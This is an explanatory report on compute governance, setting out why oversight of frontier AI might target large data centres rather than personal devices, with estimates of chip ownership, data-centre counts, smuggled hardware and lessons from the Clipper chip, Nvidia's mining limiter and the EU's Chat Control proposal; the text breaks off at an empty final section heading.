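# Governing frontier AI through large data centres rather than personal devices

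## What compute governance is and why it looks to data centres

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware as a point of control over artificial intelligence. "Compute" means both the hardware and the amount of calculation it performs to train and run AI models. Governments already practise compute governance in several forms. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022, and American, British and European programmes pay for public AI computers that researchers outside the big companies can use. One version of compute governance applies only to large data centres and their few owners, not to laptops, phones or gaming cards. It focuses on data centres because of how companies make and run frontier models, which are among the most capable general AI models at a given time.

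### What it takes to train and run a frontier model

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with instructions for multiplying them. Training sets the weights. The developer feeds in text, the model predicts the next word or piece of a word, and software measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. This process repeats over trillions of words. Running the finished model is called inference, and each word of an answer requires another pass through the weights.

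A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one multiplication or addition. Total FLOP measures how much calculation a training run used. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip or group of chips can calculate. The two are easy to confuse, and a rule may use either or both.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures needed to estimate the scale of frontier training. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip sold for use in data centres, has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision. A training run might get 30% of that, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for each other.

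2 × 10^25 ÷ (990 × 10^12 × 0.30) ≈ 6.7 × 10^10 seconds

That is about 2,100 years on one chip, so a developer would need roughly 8,700 chips to finish in 90 days. The actual run used an older chip, the Nvidia A100. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) reports, at second hand, that it took about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days. This is consistent with the estimate, because an A100 has about a third of the H100's speed. Smaller models need far less compute. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) records 574,564 H100-hours over about three months on a French public supercomputer, which is equivalent to some 270 chips running day and night. GPT-4 would have needed nearly 19 million H100-hours on the assumptions above.

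The chips training a model cannot work separately and combine their results only at the end. In the usual method, each group of chips processes its own share of the text, and the groups combine their corrections to the weights before any of them starts the next step. Chips within a group exchange even more data, because a single layer of the model may be split across several chips that have to swap partial results in the middle of a calculation. One slow link delays the rest. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes software that engineers at Meta wrote because existing communication methods were too slow for clusters of more than 100,000 chips. (A cluster is a set of chips networked to work as one system.) A cluster of that size needs more than one building. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a network that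 joins several buildings into one system, and notes that delay grows with each switch a message has to pass, which is why the buildings are kept close together.

A standard server with eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, so the 8,700 chips in the example would draw about 11 megawatts before cooling, as much as 11,000 American households. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. A data centre is the computer hardware plus everything that keeps it running: power supply, cooling, network, backup generators and guards. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023) puts a typical new data centre at 20 megawatts, enough for about 16,000 H100s, with cooling taking 10 to 30% of the power.

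Inference can run in a much smaller facility than a large data centre, since one copy of a model may need only a few dozen chips. But a popular service runs many copies. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025 and about a billion users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that about half of OpenAI's compute that year went to research and training and about half to serving users. Large data centres therefore house both training and inference.

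Fleets mix many kinds of chip, so analysts need a common unit. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the world's AI hardware, uses the H100-equivalent. This is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations divided by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion per second. That H100 speed is double the figure in the calculation above because the numbers are half as long. Each accelerator in Nvidia's newer GB200 systems counts as 2.53 H100s, while about one and a half of Amazon's Trainium2 chips equal one H100. By this measure, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The unit leaves out memory and networking, so two fleets with the same count may train a model at quite different speeds.

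### Four properties of compute

Data, algorithms and skilled people also go into a model. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than any of them, because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable and comes from a concentrated supply chain. Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, their summary of it, call suspicion of bias on that account healthy. The paper's ratings are judgements rather than measurements:

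| | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to measure | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | High | High | High | High |
| Data | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Algorithms | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Trained model | Low | Medium | Low | High |

*Detectability.* A large AI site needs a building the size of several football pitches, a grid connection, permits and sometimes billions of dollars. A dataset or a set of weights is a file that someone can copy without an outsider noticing. The paper rates compute as highly detectable, but notes that an owner could put chips underground or inside another industrial plant, and that satellite images of a data centre don't show whether the machines inside are doing AI work or hosting websites. A single gaming card is almost impossible to detect, because it draws less power than a kettle and sits in a house full of other appliances.

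Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever controls it can stop others from using it. The holder of a chip can unplug it, and a cloud company, which rents out computing over the internet, can close a customer's account. While one user occupies a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity. By contrast, once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can use it. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed. A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and sell only the model's answers, but it can't recall copies after a leak or a public release. The owner of a gaming card can also keep others off it, but a regulator who wanted to control its use would have to enter homes or put a lock inside the card. With a data centre, the regulator can deal with one company.

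*Quantifiability.* Anyone can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. It is much harder to measure what an algorithm contributes or what a trained model can do. A gaming card has a specification sheet as exact as an H100's, but nobody knows how many such cards are in private hands or where they are. Even for the largest sites, counts made from outside are rough. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) projected that a million Trainium2 chips would be online at Amazon's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, by early January 2026, in line with Amazon's own claim. Later Epoch AI documentation puts the number there at about 700,000 at the end of 2025. A regulator with a right to see the owner's inventory would not have to rely on outside estimates.

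A few companies dominate the supply chain for advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, does most of the printing. TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips at 10 nanometres and below in 2020, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* reports that it still has the vast majority of world capacity at 3 nanometres. Nvidia's share of data-centre GPU design was above 90% when Sastry and colleagues wrote. AI chip design has since become less concentrated, as Google and Amazon now install their own designs in large numbers, but TSMC also makes Google's chips, through the design firm Broadcom.

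Two more chokepoints in the supply chain have since become visible. An accelerator needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor and is made mainly by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TechInsights' *AI Supercomputers and the HBM4 Rollout* expects new entrants. An accelerator also needs advanced packaging, the step that mounts processor and memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* identifies TSMC's capacity for this step as the main bottleneck of late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor output. Phones and laptops compete with AI chips for processor capacity, so a control on processor production would affect them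 too. A control on this kind of memory or packaging would affect almost only AI.

Gaming cards also come from a concentrated industry, and a rule on manufacturers could cover them before they leave the factory, but after the sale they are widely dispersed. Detectability and practical excludability are therefore the two of the four properties that depend on size, and the case for focusing on data centres rests mostly on them.

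*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) fairly objects that policies keep invoking compute as detectable, excludable and quantifiable while assuming that the necessary technology works. This objection applies most to proposals to build controls into chips. A duty to declare a 100-megawatt site needs no new technology, although checking what happens inside the site might. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) objects that people have gone from observing that frontier research needs a lot of compute to believing that compute measures how dangerous a model is as a weapon. Sastry and colleagues concede part of this. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than 10^23 FLOP, at most a two-hundredth of GPT-4's total. Some dangerous models could need just as little compute, and rules for large data centres would miss them.

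### What governments can do with it

Sastry and colleagues divide the uses of compute governance into three kinds. Visibility is knowing who develops and runs advanced AI, for example through a requirement that cloud companies report very large computing jobs. Allocation is steering compute towards some projects or users and away from others, as when a government subsidises computing time for universities. Enforcement is using control over chips to stop or punish rule-breaking, most simply by cutting off the offender's access to compute.

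### Why the paper leaves small-scale compute out

All three uses could do harm if a government applied them to every computer, so the paper's first safeguard is to exclude small-scale AI compute and chips that have nothing to do with AI. One reason is privacy. People bank, see doctors, argue about politics and keep up friendships through computers, so a record of someone's computing is close to a record of their life. Another reason is that much of the growth in digital technology came from people trying things without asking permission. The paper also warns that an authority with the power to decide who may compute could use it to suppress dissent, and that large companies might capture that authority to keep out competitors.

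The paper uses figures on chips and costs to argue that excluding personal devices would not let frontier training escape regulation. In 2022 AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all chips at 7 nanometres or finer, and about one in 400,000 of all chips of any kind. The cost of a frontier run also keeps individuals out. Sastry and colleagues say that enough cloud computing for a run of 10^26 FLOP, the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order that President Trump has since revoked, would cost at least $100 million. However, their footnote bases that figure on GPT-4's total training compute, which was a fifth of the threshold. At the footnote's rate of $5.60 per H100-hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $520 million. Epoch AI reports that rents fell to a little over $2 an hour during 2024, which would still put the cost at around $200 million. The rules would burden very few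 companies, since *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects only a handful to be capable of frontier runs, and each of them only once or twice a year.

The paper does not claim that the separation will last. It is physically possible to link a large number of gaming cards, in one building or across many. The result would be slower than a proper cluster, but perhaps not slow enough to deter a determined group. In that case, according to the paper, governments may have to rely more on tools other than compute. A warehouse full of gaming cards is also not small-scale compute in any ordinary sense, so an exemption for personal devices needs to specify how many still count as personal.

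A regulator or treaty body that accepts the case has a good deal of work ahead of it, roughly in this order:

1. Count the owners and the sites, since a rule for the few makes sense only if they are few.
2. Decide what to exempt, after working out what rules on personal devices would require.
3. Set the size above which a site becomes a covered data centre.
4. Define the controlled chips so that consumer hardware stays outside.
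5. Decide who answers for a site when one company owns the building, another the chips, and a third rents them.
6. Find the sites that nobody declared, and keep track of chips after their sale.
7. Check what the declared sites are doing.
8. Guard against training that someone spreads over many sites below the line.
9. Move the line as chips get faster and a given capability takes less compute.

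## Counting the owners and the sites

At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, Oracle owns the AI chips, the data centre developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl own the site, and OpenAI uses the machines, as far as Epoch AI can tell from public reports. The claim that a few firms hold the world's AI compute could refer to the chip owners, the site owners or the AI developers who rent the machines. It could also mean that most of the compute is at a few sites. Each kind of concentration is measured separately, and the measures don't all support the same conclusion.

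### Who owns the chips

The best public figures cover chip owners and come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chipmakers rarely disclose how many chips each customer bought, so Epoch AI estimates the number sold by dividing the makers' revenue by typical prices. Google kept its TPUs through 2025 and rented them out, as Amazon did with its Trainium chips, so Epoch AI counts each company as the owner of all its own chips. It assigns Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group.

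Nvidia is the hard case because it makes most of the world's AI chips and sells them to many customers. It tells investors roughly how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest customers, usually about half, and financial analysts have estimated each customer's share. Bloomberg's analysts, for example, put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that total, and Microsoft presumably buys no gaming cards, so its share of data-centre revenue is 19 ÷ 0.88, or a little over 21%.

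Epoch AI then compares these shares with the buyers' reported capital spending. Analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia's chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's capital spending. That seemed wrong because Meta was investing heavily in AI, so Epoch AI raised Meta's 2025 share to about 13%. Epoch AI also makes a smaller correction for the discount that big buyers get. If they make up half the market and pay 10% less than everyone else, each of their dollars buys (1 − 0.5 × 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) ≈ 1.06 times as many chips as the average price implies.

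By this method Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly in TPUs. The total was about 20.2 million H100-equivalents, which divides roughly like this:

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
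| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together | 9.3 million | 46% |
| CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI | 0.85 million | 4% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.55 million | 3% |
| Chinese companies | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | 17% |

The second row is what remains of the 71% after Google's share, and Meta accounts for about 2.3 million of it.

Epoch AI's newsletter puts the five companies' share at about two-thirds, up from about 60% at the start of 2024. These figures look like looser or earlier versions of 71% and 63%, though the newsletter doesn't explain the difference. The "around 60%" in Epoch AI's methodology is the five companies' share of Nvidia chips alone. It is lower because it leaves out the TPUs and Trainium chips, which belong entirely to Google and Amazon. In late November 2026, the ownership series still ended with 2025, which is a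 long gap given that the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025 alone.

The combined share is more certain than the split between companies. The total for Nvidia's largest customers comes from Nvidia's own statements, while the split for 2025 is mostly extrapolated from analysts' estimates from 2024 and January 2025. The evidence for AMD's chips is even weaker, and Epoch AI puts Meta's share of AMD's main models at between 30% and 60%.

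Epoch AI explains that the dataset covers data-centre chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. It omits the smaller numbers of chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. It also omits gaming cards and laptops, so the 71% is a share of the hardware sold for AI, not of every chip that could do AI calculations.

### Owners, landlords and tenants

Pilz and Heim split a data centre into the building with its power and cooling, the hardware inside, and the computing service it provides. One company may control all three, as when a bank runs its own servers in its own building. In a colocation data centre, a landlord supplies the building, power, cooling and guards, and customers install their own machines. A cloud company can be one of those customers and rent its machines to others.

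Even the biggest companies rent buildings. TechInsights' *The World's Total Data Center Capacity is Shifting Rapidly to Hyperscale Operators* reports that hyperscale companies have over half of their capacity in data centres they built and own, and the rest in leased ones. Some of the best-known AI sites show how the roles can fall to different companies:

| Site | Owner of the chips | Owner of the building | Main user |
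|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | Crusoe and Blue Owl | OpenAI |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Amazon | Anthropic |
| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI | Anthropic |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI and outside investors | SpaceXAI and outside investors | SpaceXAI, with part rented to Anthropic |

Epoch AI assigns chips to whichever company appears to control them. For instance, it credits Colossus 2 to SpaceXAI despite the outside investors. A legal test of ownership, which Epoch AI doesn't apply, might produce a somewhat different list of owners.

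OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. There may also be other companies in between. Microsoft, for example, rents some chips from smaller clouds and rents them out to its own customers. Meta has 2.3 million H100-equivalents but has also signed deals to rent from Google and CoreWeave. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location doesn't determine who uses it, because customers can reach many of these systems remotely. Oracle, for instance, reportedly serves Chinese customers from data centres outside China.

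Tenants can also change quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes how SpaceXAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. The chips' location and owner did not change, but a register that listed SpaceXAI as the developer at Colossus 1 would have become wrong.

The developers' share of compute is smaller than the owners' share. Epoch AI estimates that in late 2025 OpenAI used 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier lab 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million, or about 6.1 million in all. Chips take weeks or months to go from sale to operation, so perhaps 12 to 16 million of the 20 million sold were running by then. The five developers would have been using between 38% and 51% of that running total. Epoch AI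 tentatively judges that they used less than half.

Much of the remaining compute is used for other purposes. Meta and Google use large models to choose advertisements and posts, and Google says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. A reporting duty on the five largest owners would therefore cover considerably more compute than a duty on the five developers, but a good part of that compute would be unrelated to frontier models. If only owners had to report, the regulator would also have to rely on them to learn who the developers are.

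### How many sites there are

In 2023 Pilz and Heim estimated that the world had 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, including 110 to 225 above 100 megawatts. They put the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000. These ranges are 70% confidence intervals and cover data centres of every kind, most of which run services such as websites, email and banking.

The nearest thing to an update comes from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. Its *Hyperscale Data Center Count Hits 1,136* (2025) reports that hyperscale companies ran 1,136 large data centres at the end of 2024. The count had reached 1,297 by the third quarter of 2025 (*Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity*, 2025), and almost 1,500 more were on the way in July 2026 (*Synergy Reports that U.S. Data Center Capacity Will Continue to Balloon*, 2026).

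These counts don't directly replace Pilz and Heim's estimate, because Synergy selects sites by who runs them, and its hyperscale companies include online shops and gaming firms as well as AI clouds. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 58% of that group's capacity, according to CRN's *Hyperscale Data Centers Hit 1,300 With AWS, Google, Microsoft Owning Over Half*.

Epoch AI keeps a dataset of AI data centres that it finds through news reports, permits, company statements and satellite images. It counts buildings as one data centre if they share a hardware owner or an operator and are close together, usually within 10 kilometres. In late November 2026 it listed 96 data centres with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment, an average of 157 megawatts each. Most are in the United States. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity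 of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

The dataset covered an estimated 46% of the AI compute in operation worldwide as of December 3, 2026, but Epoch AI gives that figure a 90% range of 30 to 79%. How many sites make up the rest depends heavily on their size. If 15.1 gigawatts is 46% of the total, and the other sites get about as much computing out of each megawatt, then the missing part is about 17.7 gigawatts. That could be:

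- about 110 sites of the same average size;
- about 350 sites of 50 megawatts;
- nearly 1,800 sites of 10 megawatts.

Nobody knows the real mix of site sizes. Epoch AI warns that its data may omit many sites below 100 megawatts, so several hundred sites seems a better guess than one hundred. A regulator could therefore have hundreds of sites to inspect even if it dealt with only a handful of owners.

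Epoch AI's two datasets also depend on each other. For most sites, Epoch AI doesn't know which chips they contain, so it infers them from what the ownership data suggest the company was buying. In turn, it bases SpaceXAI's holdings in the ownership data on its estimates of the Colossus sites. Agreement between the two datasets is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

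### How much is unaccounted for

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce international AI agreements, uses Epoch AI's data to report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips trace to a named company and that identified facilities house only 15% of them. The first figure matches the total for the seven named companies in the ownership table, but the unit should be H100-equivalents, not chips. Epoch AI puts 5.2 million H100-equivalents at known sites in March 2026, out of the same total of 20.2 million. The unit matters to anyone who has to check an inventory. CoreWeave's 852,000 H100-equivalents are about 520,000 physical chips, so an inspector who expected one serial number per unit would search for about 332,000 chips that don't exist.

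The 15% figure is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which covered 13 American sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents delivered by then. As Epoch AI added sites, its estimated coverage rose to 26% in March 2026, 44% in September and 46% in December.

A missing address matters little when the owner is known. If Microsoft has a site that researchers haven't found, a regulator with legal authority over Microsoft can order it to hand over a list of its sites. The 3.36 million H100-equivalents in the "everyone else" row are a bigger problem. That is enough for more than 380 clusters of 8,700 H100s, each able to train GPT-4 in 90 days.

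Some of those owners would be easy to find. Tesla told investors that it had 120,000 H100-equivalents for training in September 2025. Others are neoclouds (smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips) or national projects that Nvidia markets as "sovereign AI", which brought in 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025. But many holdings are small. CoreWeave has cited an estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of chips, those 15 together hold less than 0.85 million H100-equivalents, which leaves at least 2.5 million for everybody else. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that further tracing would leave about a million unexplained.

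The "everyone else" row also includes smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents of Nvidia hardware reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of American export controls, mostly through server assemblers and smaller Asian cloud companies. That would be between a tenth and almost half of that row. Adding these chips to the official Chinese holdings would raise China's share from 5.5% to between 7% and 13%. The five American companies would still be far ahead, but a treaty body could not treat the official Chinese figure as complete.

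Some chips have been sold but not yet switched on. At the end of 2025 these came to between 4 and 8 million H100-equivalents, some with server assemblers and some waiting for a data centre to get power. The ownership figures exclude Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the time. An agreement that began with a declaration of working sites would miss all of this hardware unless the declaration also covered chips in storage and on order.

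Outside researchers know least about which developers use each data centre. Epoch AI says that developers and cloud companies often keep their arrangements at a site secret, so the public may know the site's owner, address and size but not who trains models there.

### Whether concentration is rising

Concentration among chip owners rose through 2025 but may have peaked. Nvidia said that its five largest cloud and internet customers supplied slightly over 50% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2026, and that other customers were driving growth. Epoch AI puts the five companies' share at over 55% for the year as a whole. Nvidia stands to gain from this shift and invests in neoclouds so that a few powerful buyers don't dominate its market.

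Anthropic is also becoming an owner. It ordered $21 billion worth of Google-designed TPUs from Broadcom, which mentioned one gigawatt of capacity for 2026. Epoch AI estimates that this equals roughly 600,000 chips. Each chip is equivalent to about 2.3 H100s, so together they would amount to 1.4 million H100-equivalents. That is more than CoreWeave, or all Chinese companies combined, officially held at the end of 2025.

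Concentration among developers is rising. OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025 while the world's tripled. As a simple illustration, Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's working compute and kept growing at those relative rates, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. The assumption is crude because it extrapolates from two years of OpenAI's growth to well past the point where chip production might limit it. But both companies were still adding compute faster than the industry in 2026.

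The concentration of computing capacity among sites shows no clear trend. The capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and Epoch AI now estimates Colossus 2 at almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. But the world's stock of AI computing capacity triples each year, which means it doubles about every seven and a half months, so the largest site has kept roughly the same share of the total. Synergy counts 74 companies expanding their data centres in the United States, although seven hyperscalers account for much of the growth.

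These shifts make a fixed list of regulated companies a poor basis for a rule. A list of the five largest owners at the end of 2025 would leave out Anthropic's new chips, CoreWeave and both Colossus sites. A rule that applies to anyone above a certain size would cover them without an amendment.

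## What rules on personal devices would require

A rule that covers only owners above a certain size leaves out almost every private person with a computer. To cover them too, a regulator could require shops to register buyers of fast graphics cards, manufacturers to build a lock or monitor into each card, or suppliers of drivers and apps to check what a machine is doing. The United States already restricts exports of some gaming cards, but this does not control what people do with the cards at home. Three attempts by governments and companies to control personal devices for other purposes show what happens.

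### Homes and data centres compared

| | Large data centres | Personal devices |
|---|---|---|
| Regulated parties | Five companies with 71% of AI compute, and probably several hundred sites | Buyers of about 44 million new graphics cards a year |
| What an inspection can reveal | Trade secrets, and customers' data if inspectors may read it | The owner's messages, health, money and politics |
| Who can be fined | A company with accounts, permits and a legal address | The owner, or a maker or shop held responsible for its customers |
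| How controls get in and stay working | Technicians fit equipment on site and come back to check it | The control ships inside the card or its software and has to survive years in the owner's hands |
| Legitimate use caught | Cloud services, advertising, science and banking | Games, video editing, design, study and hobbies |

The 44 million is the total of quarterly shipments of graphics cards for desktop PCs in 2025, based on figures from the market research firm Jon Peddie Research. *PC Graphics Add-in Board Shipments Up 27% QoQ in 2Q25* (2025) reports 11.6 million for the second quarter, up 27% on the first, which implies about 9.1 million for the first. Jon Peddie Research (2025) counted 12.0 million in the third quarter, and *PC Graphics Add-In Board Shipments Drop to 11M in Q4 2025* (2026) reports 11.5 million for the fourth.

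9.1 + 11.6 + 12.0 + 11.5 ≈ 44 million cards

Card makers ship about 5,000 graphics cards an hour, day and night. Every quarter of an hour, they ship about as many cards as there were hyperscale data centres in late 2025, when Synergy Research Group counted 1,297. Sales have not slowed since, and Peddie reports 12.5 million cards for the second quarter of 2026. These figures include many cards too slow for serious AI work, and some buyers take more than one, but they leave out gaming laptops, consoles and phones.

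A lock built into next year's cards would also do nothing about those already in use. The same firm's recent forecasts range from 152 to 193 million cards in use by the end of the decade. At the 2025 rate of sales, replacing that many would take about three and a half to four and a half years, even if every buyer threw away an old card.

Fines would also be harder to apply to home computers. A data centre company that breaks a rule has revenue to lose and can't easily move its building. With a home computer, the regulator has to establish who was using it, and that person may be a minor. It could fine the manufacturer instead, but then the manufacturer has to police its customers. More devices would mean more false alarms. If a monitor built into one year's graphics cards wrongly flagged one owner in a thousand, 44,000 people would have to show that they had broken no rule.

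The privacy difference is less simple than the table suggests. Sastry and colleagues also warn about the privacy of cloud companies' customers, and many of OpenAI's users tell its chatbot things they would tell a doctor. An inspector who could read the logs of one data centre running that chatbot would learn more about more people than a police force could by searching homes for a year.

Limiting what the inspector sees protects the company's users. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed, proposes tests that run on a company's records under joint control and, at a minimum, report only whether the company complied. The company would store usage records securely, perhaps for only a few days. Engineers could in principle put a similar test on a home computer, but the owner would then have to accept a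 government-approved program that can look at everything on the machine. Europeans have been arguing about that kind of arrangement since 2022.

Baker and colleagues also explain that a resource is easier to oversee if people use it for little besides large-scale AI, because an inspector can then watch it without watching much else. High-end AI chips in data centres are fairly specialised, more so than electricity, water or training data. A gaming card is a poor candidate for oversight by this test, since nearly everything its owner does with it is irrelevant to the regulator.

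### The Clipper chip, 1993 to 1996

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a chip that would encrypt telephone calls and still let the police listen to them. Officials expected criminals to start buying phones with encryption that wiretaps could not overcome. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, designed the chip's encryption method and kept it secret.

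Every chip had its own key. The government planned to split each key in two and keep one half at the federal standards institute and the other at an office of the Treasury. When two people began a call, their phones set up a new key for that call. The chip then sent a short packet down the line containing its serial number and a copy of the call key encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could read the serial number, collect the two halves of the chip's key from the agencies, and use them to decrypt the call key and then the conversation.

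Private citizens and companies did not have to use the chip. The administration made it a voluntary federal standard in February 1994 and hoped that government orders would lead other buyers to adopt it. Civil liberties groups objected that the two agencies would hold the keys to people's phones, which would tempt thieves and later governments. Cryptographers disliked having to trust a method they couldn't examine. Manufacturers doubted that foreigners would buy a phone that American agencies could open, especially when encryption software without such access was already available for free. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that users could keep the encryption while making the packet for the police useless.

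AT&T built a telephone device with the chip, but its main customer was the government, and by 1996 the administration had given up on the plan. Official papers released in 1995 had already concluded that such a scheme would work only if every encryption product included it, which would require a law. People with something to hide will decline a voluntary control, and a compulsory one works only if the government also bans the alternatives. For AI, these would include every older card without the lock.

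### Nvidia's mining limiter, 2021 to 2022

Nvidia made its attempt without government involvement. In early 2021 gamers could hardly find graphics cards, partly because people were using them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid card owners for repeating a particular calculation. In February Nvidia released a gaming card that detected this calculation and ran it at about half speed. It extended the limiter to several other models in May and sold a separate line of products to miners.

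Everyone who bought one of these cards got the limiter, even people with no interest in mining. Some customers objected that mining was legal and that they had paid for the card's full performance. They also suspected that Nvidia wanted to charge two groups of customers separately for much the same chip.

By May 2022 miners had defeated the limiter and recovered full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, and Nvidia dropped the limiter soon afterwards.

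Nvidia had advantages that a regulator would lack. It designed the chip, wrote the software that ran it, and had one well-known calculation to look for. AI training is harder to single out because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, as do many other uses of graphics cards. Modern games, for example, run small neural networks to sharpen the picture. A limiter broad enough to catch training would probably slow some of those other uses too.

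### Scanning messages on phones in the EU

The European Commission's proposal of May 2022, which opponents call "Chat Control", aims to stop people from sharing images of child sexual abuse and from grooming children online. According to Mondaq's *Chat Control*, messaging services, app stores and companies that host content would have to assess and reduce the risk of abuse. If that was not enough, a court or an independent authority could order a service to scan its users' content, for up to 24 months to find images of abuse and up to 12 months to find grooming.

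Software finds known images by comparing each picture's digital fingerprint with a list. Detecting new images and grooming requires AI to classify the content. Both methods need access to the message, and end-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read it, so the scan has to run on the phone. Bluewin's *EU Reaches Consensus on "Chat Monitoring"* (2026) describes client-side scanning as software that checks messages, photos and videos on the device before they are encrypted and sent. The messaging company would have the legal duty to scan, but the scanner would run on the phones of people who are not suspected of any wrongdoing.

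The EU's data protection authorities warned in 2022 that general access to people's communications could strike at the core of the right to privacy, and that tools for finding new material still made many mistakes. *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (2026), a report on the German news site netzpolitik.org, quotes a December 2026 letter in which more than 600 scientists from 34 countries repeated both concerns. They added that scanning on the device would undermine encryption.

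Child protection groups disagree. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) notes that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks down abuse images, calls matching against known images effective and privacy-preserving. Ireland held the rotating presidency of the Council of member states in late 2026, and the charity told its government that children would be at risk without a quick agreement (O'Keeffe, 2026, *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*). The victims' interests matter a great deal, and the three sides have now been negotiating for more than four years.

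Compulsory scanning of everyone has lost support in that time. The European Parliament voted in 2023 to keep encrypted messages out of any scanning order. In October 2025 the Danish presidency proposed dropping compulsory orders and keeping only voluntary scanning by companies. The temporary law that allowed voluntary scanning expired in April 2026. A new one, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), followed in July. It runs until April 2028 and does not cover end-to-end encrypted messages or audio.

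The permanent law was still undecided in early December 2026. Negotiators had provisionally agreed by June to leave encrypted messages out. But according to the netzpolitik.org report, an Irish presidency proposal leaked on 1 December would mean that the rules on voluntary scanning no longer explicitly protected those messages. The German Bar Association warned that companies might then be able to scan on the device. The Parliament wanted compulsory orders, but only against particular suspects. Ambassadors discussed the file on 2 December, and the next round of talks was due on 8 December.

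The scanning that EU law permitted in December 2026 took place on five companies' own systems: Google, LinkedIn, Meta, Microsoft and Yubo. This partly supports the case for regulating a few large operators, because lawmakers found it much easier to allow scanning on those systems than on hundreds of millions of phones. However, the July regulation acknowledges that even voluntary scanning interferes with the privacy of all users. A rule is easier to run when it covers only five companies, but that doesn't reduce the number of people whose messages they scan.

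### Whether the comparison is fair

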